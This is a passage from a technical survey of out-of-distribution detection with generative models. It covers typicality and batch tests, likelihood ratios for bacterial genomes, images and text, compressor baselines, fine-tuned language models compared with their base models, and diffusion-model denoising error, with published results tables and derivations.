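Suppose the average log-likelihood of foreign images is two standard deviations from that of ID images. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed, a tolerance that accepts 99% of single ID images extends about 2.6 standard deviations on either side of the ID mean, so most foreign images pass. Averaging over ten images makes the standard deviation $\sqrt{10}$ times smaller, so the same gap becomes 6.3 standard deviations and the detector flags nearly every foreign batch.

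The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. NotMNIST contains images of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
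| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

False alarms stayed between 1% and 5% for all of these models. Ten images were enough to detect house numbers every time.

The bootstrap contributes little to this success. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood flagged 44% of the house-number batches at $M=2$ and all of them at $M=10$, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2%. A test that checks only the length of the flow's output $z$, flagging a batch if its vectors lie too far from the shell of radius $\sqrt{3072}$, caught only 9% of the house-number batches at $M=2$ and 35% at $M=25$. Most of the difference between house numbers and photographs is in the log-determinant,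 which the length of $z$ does not include.

Step 1 also departs from the theory by estimating entropy from training data instead of samples from the model. When the estimate came from generated samples, the test with the Glow model trained on clothing images flagged none of the NotMNIST batches of 25, whereas it flagged all of them with the training-data estimate. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among generated samples. In practice, then, the test measures whether a batch has the same average likelihood as the training data. A batch of the model's own samples might well fail it, because Kamkari and colleagues found that such samples have low likelihoods.

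### Foreign data with a matching average

The PixelCNN trained on clothing flagged only 1% of the letter batches, whatever their size, because the likelihood histograms for clothing and letters almost coincide. As $M$ grows, the average negative log-likelihood of foreign batches converges to the sum of divergence and entropy that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used to explain the reversed likelihoods. The test can detect the foreign data only if this sum differs from the average for the training data, so it fails at any batch size if a larger divergence exactly offsets a lower entropy.

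This happened with a Glow trained on CelebA's faces. Its likelihoods for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the CIFAR images was even closer to the entropy estimate than the average for held-out faces, so any tolerance tight enough to reject the CIFAR images would also have rejected the faces. CIFAR-100 is also hard to detect with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, where the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

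The overlap depends on the model as well as the data. The VAE trained on clothing flagged 99% of two-image batches of letters, and the PixelCNN and VAE trained on faces showed less overlap with the CIFAR sets than Glow did. However, a developer who does not know which foreign data will arrive cannot choose a model on this basis.

A test that uses more than the likelihood can distinguish sets of inputs whose likelihoods overlap. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of inputs within each of two sets with the average similarity between the sets. Nalisnick and colleagues measured similarity using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, which can differ between images of equal likelihood. With the PixelCNN, this test flagged every batch of ten letter images. But it flagged only 27% of batches of ten handwritten digits, whereas the typicality test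 had flagged every such batch.

The test also has trouble with mixed batches, because it averages over all $M$ inputs. If only a tenth of the inputs are foreign, the average moves by a tenth as much, and the batch has to be about a hundred times larger for the shift to be equally detectable. Different kinds of foreign input can also cancel out in the average. Under the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a batch with no photographs, only thirteen uniform gray images and three images of random noise, would average 3.44 bits per dimension. That is close to the 3.464 of real photographs, so the batch would probably pass.

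### Several statistics for a single image

The typicality test also runs on single images, but it loses the benefit of averaging. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a bound on how often a batch of $M$ ID inputs falls outside the tolerance around the true entropy:

$$P(\text{outside}) \le \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\mathrm{Var}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]\right) .$$

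Larger batches shrink the variance term but not the divergence, which reflects how poorly the model fits the data. With a batch of one ($M=1$), the variance isn't reduced at all, so the tolerance has to be wide.

To fix this, the paper measures several statistics of each image. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of $z$ and the log-determinant. For a VAE, there are five, including the reconstruction term and the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The detector estimates the density of each statistic over the training images by placing a small bump at every observed value and adding the bumps. To test an image, it sums the logarithms of the estimated densities at that image's values and marks the image as OOD if the total is low. A variant replaces the separate estimates with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary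 around all the statistics jointly.

The separate parts can differ even when the totals match. If ID images typically have parts of −10 and 4, and a foreign image has −12 and 6, both total −6, but each part of the foreign image is unusual. With the Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images overlapped with faces in total likelihood but separated from them in a plot of the two parts against each other. The AUROC rose from 0.634 for single-image typicality to 0.861 with the bumps and 0.949 with the support vector machine.

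The added statistics did not make the detector sensitive to content. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of only 0.569 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.533 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiments also cast doubt on WAIC, the ensemble method, which scored 0.143 on house numbers. Alexander Alemi was an author of both this paper and the WAIC paper. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original WAIC results either.

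Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the single-image tests on flow-matching models, a newer kind of normalizing flow that turns noise into data by following a learned velocity field. They also proposed their own test, based on the vector $z$ that the flow computes from an image. If the image is ID, the 3,072 values of $z$ should behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides a whole sample to test.

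The method computes two statistics from these values. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, measures how far their distribution departs from the normal curve. The second is the standard deviation of the power spectrum divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 for independent noise and higher if neighboring values are correlated. The detector converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out ID images and uses the larger percentile as its score. The table compares AUROCs from the two papers, and the density-of-states figures are for the version that uses separate estimates.

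| Model | Trained on → tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Test on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, 2020 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | – |
| Glow, 2020 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | – |
| Glow, 2020 | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | – |
| Flow matching, 2026 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
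| Flow matching, 2026 | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

The density-of-states method lost much of its advantage on the newer models, and on faces it did worse than chance. Image resizing may explain part of the drop. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the face photographs to CIFAR-10 size, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images leaves a blur that makes detection trivial. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk.

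Another reason is that CIFAR-10 contains photographs with extremely high and extremely low likelihoods. The typicality test ranked some of its plainest photographs as less typical than any house-number image. The test on $z$ avoids most of this bias but is still less reliable on plain backgrounds, which remain visible as patches in $z$ even for CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Testing a batch of latent vectors

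In *Revisiting flow generative models for Out-of-distribution detection*, Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) test a batch by comparing its whole distribution of $z$ with the Gaussian that the flow should produce. Because a flow is invertible, two distributions that differ in pixel space also differ in the space of $z$. Out-of-distribution data can pass the typicality test if their average likelihood matches that of the training data, but their distribution of $z$ will still differ from that of the training data.

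Comparing distributions directly in thousands of dimensions would take far more data than a batch contains, so the method reduces the problem to one dimension by projecting every $z$ in the batch onto a random direction. If the vectors follow a standard Gaussian, their projections onto any direction of unit length follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks this by finding the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the projections and that of the Gaussian.

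Trained flows do not map even ID data exactly to a Gaussian, so the plain test could flag ID batches because of the model's own errors. A second version accounts for this by comparing two samples with each other instead of one sample with the ideal Gaussian. Jiang (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Deep Generative Models*, describes the approach as robust across datasets and types of data. However, random directions make narrow shifts harder to detect. If the mean of $z$ moves by $\delta$ along a single axis, its projection onto a random direction typically moves by only about $\delta/55$ for an image of CIFAR-10's size.

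### Two-sample tests without a generative model

A batch test does not need a density. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reduced each image to a few numbers and compared the numbers from new data with those from held-out source data. For the reduction, they tried principal components, random projections, autoencoders and the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. They ran either MMD on all the numbers together or a separate KS test on each. With $K$ separate tests, they lowered the significance level from 0.05 to $0.05/K$ to limit the overall false alarm rate.

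The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotated images and missing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts detected with separate tests, by the number of new images. The domain classifier is a network trained to tell source images from new ones. Better-than-chance accuracy on held-out images signals a shift.

| Representation | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
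|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Class probabilities worked best overall, and anyone monitoring a classifier already has them. However, they require labeled training data and can miss a shift that leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, a limitation Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge for any such reduction. With class probabilities, 20 images were enough to detect 54% of large shifts, but small shifts took 10,000 images to reach the same rate.

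These rates do not show that generative models make better batch tests. Rabanser and colleagues mostly altered images from the same dataset, often only a fraction of them, whereas the typicality experiments replaced whole batches with images from another dataset. Rabanser and colleagues also left likelihoods out of their comparison.

Their tests even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. A KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, but the shift did not harm the classifier. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, the team used the domain classifier to pick out the new images that looked least like the original data, obtained labels for them and measured the original classifier's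 accuracy on them. This requires labels for only a small part of the new data.

### Locating the variables that shifted

An operator who knows that a batch has shifted still needs to find out which sensor to repair. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) considers an attacker who controls one sensor in a network and replays its readings from an earlier day. The replayed readings look normal, both individually and in their overall distribution, but they no longer agree with those of the other sensors. The test therefore checks whether the distribution of each variable $x_j$, given all the others $x_{-j}$, has changed.

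Computing all these conditional distributions from a deep density model would be slow, but their gradients are easy to obtain. Since $p(x) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j})\,p(x_{-j})$ and the last factor does not depend on $x_j$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) .$$

Each component of the score function thus belongs to one variable's conditional distribution, and a single backward pass through the model gives all of them. The method fits one density model $\hat p$ to reference data and another, $\hat q$, to the new data, then computes for each variable

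$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log \hat p(x) - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log \hat q(x)\right)^2\right] .$$

The method sets its alarm threshold with a bootstrap and flags the variable with the largest $\gamma_j$ as the suspected source of the shift. With only two sensors, it could not always identify the attacked one, because breaking their correlation changes both conditional distributions. The attacked sensor is easier to identify in a larger network because it loses its correlation with all its neighbors, while each neighbor loses its correlation with only that sensor.

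In simulations with 25 sensors, the method worked better when the attacked sensor shared more information with the others. At a mutual information of 0.2, it detected the attack and identified the right sensor in 96% of cases, and 93% of its alarms were correct. At 0.01, it succeeded in only 13% of cases. Testing each sensor's distribution separately detected essentially none of the attacks. The method used a simple Gaussian model, although the simulated readings were far from Gaussian.

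*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) locates shifts without a density model. It trains a classifier to separate reference data from new data and uses each variable's importance in the classifier's predictions to find the variables that changed.

Kulinski and colleagues found attacks much harder to detect in real data streams. They simulated attacks on household energy measurements, gas sensors and state-level counts of COVID-19 deaths, all of which drift over time even without an attack. The ordinary bootstrap raised an alarm every time. Drawing the bootstrap batches from contiguous stretches of clean data made the threshold allow for drift, but detection of attacks on the energy data then fell to 9%. When the team shuffled the same data to remove the drift, the rate was 96%. Replacing the Gaussian with a normalizing flow raised detection on the unshuffled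 energy data to 63%, but only 55% of the alarms were correct, barely better than the 50% from always raising an alarm. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about how the data normally change, it is difficult and sometimes impossible to tell an attack from natural drift.

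## Likelihood ratios for bacterial genomes, images and text

Biologists keep discovering new kinds of bacteria. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has identified. A classifier trained on known bacteria will assign such a sequence to one of its classes, sometimes with high confidence, and a doctor diagnosing sepsis could act on the error. The team therefore asked whether a generative model trained on the bacteria known by a cutoff year could flag DNA from bacteria discovered later.

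The classes are genera, the taxonomic level above species. The training data came from ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. The OOD test data came from 60 genera discovered after the start of 2016, and the team used another 60, discovered between those dates, for tuning. The ID test data came from genomes that were released after the start of 2016 but belong to the ten training genera. The team cut all genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a length that sequencing machines commonly produce.

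The generative model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It predicted each letter (A, C, G or T) from the letters before it and was correct 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its likelihood separated the old genera from the new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

Ren and colleagues traced the weakness to GC content, the share of a fragment's letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. To see how GC content can dominate a likelihood, suppose a model has learned only letter frequencies, from training data with a GC content of 60%. It gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. Each G or C then adds $\log_2(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.585$ bits more to the log-likelihood than an A or T. A 250-letter fragment with a GC content of 70% has 50 more Gs and Cs than one with 50%, so its log-likelihood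 is about 29 bits higher, whichever bacterium it came from. The LSTM learned much more than letter frequencies, but its likelihood still depended heavily on GC content.

### Subtracting a background model

The remedy is to train a second model that captures only such general statistics and subtract its log-likelihood. Ren and colleagues assume that an input $x$ splits into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the training classes, and that the two parts are independent:

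$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S) .$$

Let $p_\theta$ be the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. The logarithm of their ratio is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} .$$

If both models fit the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term remains. A low ratio marks the input as OOD. In an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood is a sum over positions, so the subtraction works letter by letter and doesn't require labels for the background positions.

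To obtain the background model, the team trained the same architecture on mutated copies of the training data. Each letter has probability $\mu$ of mutating into a different letter chosen at random. At $\mu = 0.1$, a pattern of ten letters stays intact only 35% of the time, while the GC content in the example above falls only from 60% to 58.7%. A background model that had learned those new frequencies would favor the GC-rich fragment by 25 bits. Subtracting those 25 bits reduces the fragment's lead from 29 bits to 4.

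The example also shows why the mutation rate needs tuning. At $\mu = 0.01$ about 90% of the ten-letter patterns survive, so the background model learns nearly everything the ordinary model does and the subtraction removes the signal. At $\mu = 0.2$ only 11% survive, but the letter frequencies shift further and the remaining lead from GC content grows to 8 bits.

The assumption that background and content are independent is doubtful. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) asked how well it holds in practice and suggested that a background effect such as darkening an image might break it. In DNA, the same four letters that determine the GC content also form the meaningful patterns. Zhang and colleagues, who had trained the PixelCNN restricted to nearby pixels, add that not every image divides into background and content, and that there is no principled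 justification for using random mutation to sample backgrounds.

Even where the assumption holds, the subtraction discards information. If a new bacterium differed from the training genera only in GC content, the ratio would cancel the only difference that could identify it as new. Ren and colleagues accept this because they count an input as OOD only if it belongs to a new class.

### Results and the choice of mutation rate

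The table compares AUROCs for the likelihood, the ratio and an ensemble of 20 classifiers. The ensemble treats an input as OOD if no class has a high probability after averaging over the classifiers. Only the ensemble needs class labels. The image experiments used PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN.

| Trained on → tested on | Likelihood | Ratio | 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old genera → new genera | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
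| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 | 0.946 |

Black pixels play the same role in the clothing images as GC content does in the genomes. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood, and handwritten digits are mostly black. Per-pixel maps showed that the likelihood depended mostly on the background, while the likelihood ratio depended mostly on the object.

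On genomes, the likelihood ratio reduced the false-positive rate at 80% detection from 66% to 47%, which is still far too high for flagging single fragments. New genera that are genetically distant from the training genera were generally easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC. *Lelliottia*, one of the closest, had an AUROC of 0.535 with the ratio and 0.866 with the classifiers. *Dietzia* showed the opposite pattern, with 0.796 for the ratio and 0.306 for the classifiers, so the higher average does not reflect the large differences between genera.

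Ren and colleagues chose the mutation rate $\mu$ and the strength of a penalty on large weights by measuring detection on the 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. Without the penalty, AUROC on these genera rose from 0.551 at $\mu = 0.01$ to 0.763 at $\mu = 0.2$. With the penalty, the best AUROC was 0.775, at $\mu = 0.1$. Tuning on ID fragments with 10% of their letters mutated, instead of real OOD data, led to the same settings. The team chose 10% because genomes from the same bacterial family are about 90% identical on average.

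For images, the stand-ins were less reliable. Tuning on clothing images with 2% of their pixels mutated led to a setting that detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.958. But the same setting scored 0.414, worse than chance, in the tuning experiments on NotMNIST's letters, and the best of the nine settings reached only 0.798. A developer who tuned on stand-ins and tested on digits would have missed the problem with letters.

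### Compressors and other comparison models

Later work kept the numerator of the ratio and changed the denominator. Andi Zhang and Damon Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), give a common framework for these methods. If the OOD data came from a known distribution $p_{\text{out}}$, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would make

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

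the best possible detection score, meaning that no other score detects more OOD inputs at the same false-positive rate. In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so each method substitutes a proxy. Bishop's rule fits the framework too, with a uniform distribution as its proxy, since dividing a constant by the likelihood ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does. On this view the high likelihood of house numbers is no paradox, because house numbers look nothing like samples from a uniform distribution, which are random noise. Every detector needs some assumption about the OOD data, and the proxy makes it explicit.

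Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor as the proxy in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). They had noticed that models give simpler images higher likelihoods. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until the image was a single color, its likelihood rose steadily. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9. On house numbers, Glow's likelihood was hardly more informative than file size alone, with an AUROC of 0.083 against 0.077.

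A lossless compressor implies a probability model, because a file of $n$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-n}$. With $L(x)$ for the compressed size in bits per dimension, the logarithm of the ratio becomes

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x) ,$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and higher values more foreign. Averages from Zhang and colleagues show the effect on a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor:

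| | PixelCNN | FLIF | $S$ | Bits saved per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.12 | 4.19 | −1.07 | 3,290 |
| House number | 2.13 | 2.93 | −0.80 | 2,460 |

The house number takes fewer bits to encode than a photograph under either model. However, the PixelCNN's saving over FLIF is 830 bits smaller for the house number, so the house number now ranks as further out-of-distribution. Serrà and colleagues also suggest flagging any image with $S > 0$, a fixed threshold that would need no tuning. With these averages, it would fail to flag the typical house number.

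The result depends on the compressor. If PNG replaces FLIF in the same calculation, with averages of 5.87 and 5.68 bits per dimension, $S$ comes to −2.75 for photographs and −3.55 for house numbers, and the order flips back. Serrà and colleagues, who left file headers out of the sizes, did not see a reversal with PNG, but their AUROCs for Glow also varied widely:

| Trained on → tested on | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
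|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

JPEG2000 is the best compressor for house numbers but does no better than guessing for digits. Serrà and colleagues call the method parameter-free, apart from the choice of model and compressor, but whether it works can depend on that choice. Their scores are also somewhat inflated because they used training images as the ID data. Under Glow with FLIF, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 against the training photographs, when a sound detector would score 0.5. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect only that the model had not trained on those images.

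Zhang and colleagues replaced the compressor with their restricted PixelCNN. Dividing the full model's likelihood by the restricted model's keeps the part that depends on layout and objects, which had raised the likelihood only of the photographs. The ratio reached an AUROC of 0.969 on house numbers, 0.949 on faces and, for models trained on clothing, 1.000 on digits. Here too the result depends on how the denominator is limited. If the restricted model conditions on a larger neighborhood, it approaches the full model, and the ratio approaches 1 for every image.

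A VAE can provide its own comparison. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) took the encoder's distribution over hidden causes for a test image and refitted it to that one image, leaving the decoder fixed. The detection score is the resulting improvement in the lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal{L}(x; q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q_{\text{encoder}}) ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the bound and $q$ the distribution over $z$. Training has already fitted the encoder to ID images, so refitting should gain little on them and more on foreign images. The price is a separate optimization for every test image.

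Havtorn and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, used a VAE with several layers of hidden variables, in which the lower layers mostly carry fine detail and the upper layers more general content. They computed a comparison bound by inferring only the upper layers from the image and letting the model fill in the lower ones. For an ID image, the upper layers should account for much of the content. A foreign image may still reconstruct well, but only with the help of the lower layers, so the gap between the full bound and the comparison bound is larger. Neither VAE method needs outside data, but both also rest on a guess that the encoder or the upper layers will describe foreign images poorly.

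### Perplexity and classifier confidence on text

Text allows a cleaner test of which shifts each kind of detector can identify. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text much as Ren and colleagues divide an input. Semantic features, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, help predict the label, while background features, such as "movie" or "book", do not. A shift in the background features is a covariate shift.

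They compared two detectors. The first was the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model that they fine-tuned on the ID texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word), so it does not grow with the length of the text. The second was the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, measured as the probability of its most likely class. If background features are independent of the label, they cancel out of that probability:

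$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x_S \mid y)\,p(y) .$$

A new background therefore doesn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence, whereas the likelihood a language model assigns to a text depends on every word. The table gives AUROCs for some of the dataset pairs, along with the classifier's accuracy on ID and OOD text where the ID labels also apply to the OOD text.

| ID → OOD | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Accuracy, ID → OOD |
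|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics → 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Encyclopedia, 4 classes → other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| SST-2 film reviews → IMDB film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | 93.8% → 92.0% |
| SST-2 film reviews → Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Entailment, SNLI → RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% → 67.5% |
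| Entailment, MNLI → RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8% → 76.5% |

Perplexity detected the shift better than the classifier's confidence did on 11 of the 12 background pairs, but worse on both semantic pairs. The Yelp row shows a drawback of being sensitive to background shifts. The language model separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews than on its own test set. Low confidence would have been misleading there, so the classifier's near-chance AUROC is partly a good sign. Perplexity was more useful in detecting the shift from SNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell by more than 22 points.

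Both detectors generally failed on datasets built to expose a classifier's reliance on misleading cues. The classifier could be wrong with high confidence. Repeated phrases make a text easy to predict, much as a uniform color makes an image easy to predict, and they raised the text's probability enough that the language model did not flag it.

### A fine-tuned language model against its base

The ratio needs a comparison model for text in general, and anyone who fine-tunes an open language model already has one in the base model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's. A high value means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more predictable, or made it less so. The idea was not new, and earlier work with GPT-2 had found it inferior to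 a method based on contrastive learning, but this team used Llama 2 and Mistral, open models from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were:

| ID → OOD | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant → two held-out kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150, requests of 150 kinds → requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
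| Enron, ordinary email → spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages → spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Most of the contrast in the first row comes from length, although the row resembles a text version of the house-number result. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review sentences, and a longer text has a lower total likelihood. Perplexity would have been a fairer baseline. Length may also help the likelihood ratio. If fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of newsgroup posts by 0.1 bits per word, the log ratio is 30 bits for a 300-word post but only 2 bits for a 20-word post, so a short text looks out-of-distribution whatever its topic.

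CLINC150 is a harder test because the foreign requests come from the same domain. The ratio beat the contrastive method on it, which scored 0.902, but a detector that used the 150 class labels reached 0.982. A larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, still scored below that detector, at 0.915.

The ratio was less reliable on short questions. For MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio on the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.130 when the out-of-distribution questions were yes-or-no questions on general topics. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751. For a model fine-tuned on law, the same formula gave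 only 0.131, while scoring the answer alone gave 0.888. Only the ratio on the answer alone stayed above chance in all the law and mathematics comparisons, with values from 0.614 to 0.992, though the theory had given no reason to prefer it in advance.

The text-message row shows the effect of a poor proxy in the denominator. A base model is a good proxy for foreign text that is ordinary language, but spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The misspellings lower the likelihood under both models, so the ratio cancels the evidence that makes the raw likelihood effective. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the denominator on spam, the AUROC for text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. Developers can do this only if they already have examples of the foreign text.

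## Diffusion models on twelve pairs of image datasets

Unlike likelihood ratios, most detectors based on diffusion models use a single network. The basic version adds noise to an image, lets the denoiser remove it and measures how far the result is from the original:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big\|x - D_\theta(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\sigma)\big\|^2 .$$

This is the training loss for one image at noise level $\sigma$. Training makes it small on ID images, so a large value should indicate an OOD image.

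Reconstruction quality depends on the noise level. The model can restore almost any image nearly perfectly when little noise is added, but too much noise leaves it without enough information to restore even familiar images. DDPM-OOD, which Mark Graham and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore starts from several noise levels. As Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, the model denoises step by step from each starting level until it reaches a clean image. The detector measures the reconstruction error, standardizes it against the errors of ID images from the same level and combines the results across levels. LMD, which Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues also proposed in 2023, hides part of the image and has the diffusion model fill it in.

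Both methods assume that a model reconstructs familiar inputs well and foreign ones badly, an assumption Salehi and colleagues criticized in autoencoders. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) tested it on twelve pairs of datasets, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA each as ID data against the other three. For networks trained on SVHN, the denoising error separated the datasets almost perfectly. With SVHN as the OOD data, however, its AUROC was 0.148 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for those trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR networks restored SVHN's house numbers better than the kind of photographs they had trained on, a reversal similar to the one known from likelihoods.

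### Why foreign images can be easier to denoise

Javid and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the error gap into two parts. Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for the ID distribution $p$, and $D_q$ the best one for the foreign distribution $q$. The detector has only $D_p$. Its error on a foreign input is

$$x - D_p = (x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p) .$$

Squaring and averaging leaves no cross term, because $D_q$ is already the average of the foreign inputs that fit the noisy one, so $x - D_q$ averages to zero. Subtracting the ID error then gives the gap between foreign and ID data:

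$$\Delta = \Big(\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p\|^2\Big) + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_q-D_p\|^2 .$$

The bracket compares how easy the two datasets are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. The last term measures the mismatch between the two denoisers and is never negative. If the foreign data are easy enough to denoise, the bracket is negative and larger in magnitude than the last term, so the foreign data get the smaller error.

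Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem split the average likelihood of foreign data in much the same way, into a divergence and an entropy. A formula in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) implies that the mismatch term, weighted by $\sigma^{-3}$ and integrated over all noise levels, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the foreign distribution and the ID one. Replacing the likelihood with the denoising error therefore does not remove the advantage of simple images.

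Shoushtari and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their formula, that the denoising error must be larger on OOD inputs on average. But the formula shows that $D_p$ does worse than $D_q$ on the same OOD data. A detector compares the errors of $D_p$ on two different datasets, and that comparison also depends on the bracket.

A one-dimensional example shows how the bracketed term can dominate. Suppose the ID data are Gaussian with mean 0, and both the data and the noise have variance 1. The best denoiser for these data halves its input, and its average squared error at a point $x$ is $x^2/4 + 1/4$. The error averages 0.5 over the ID data but only 0.31 over foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. This is the variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues, with denoising error in place of density.

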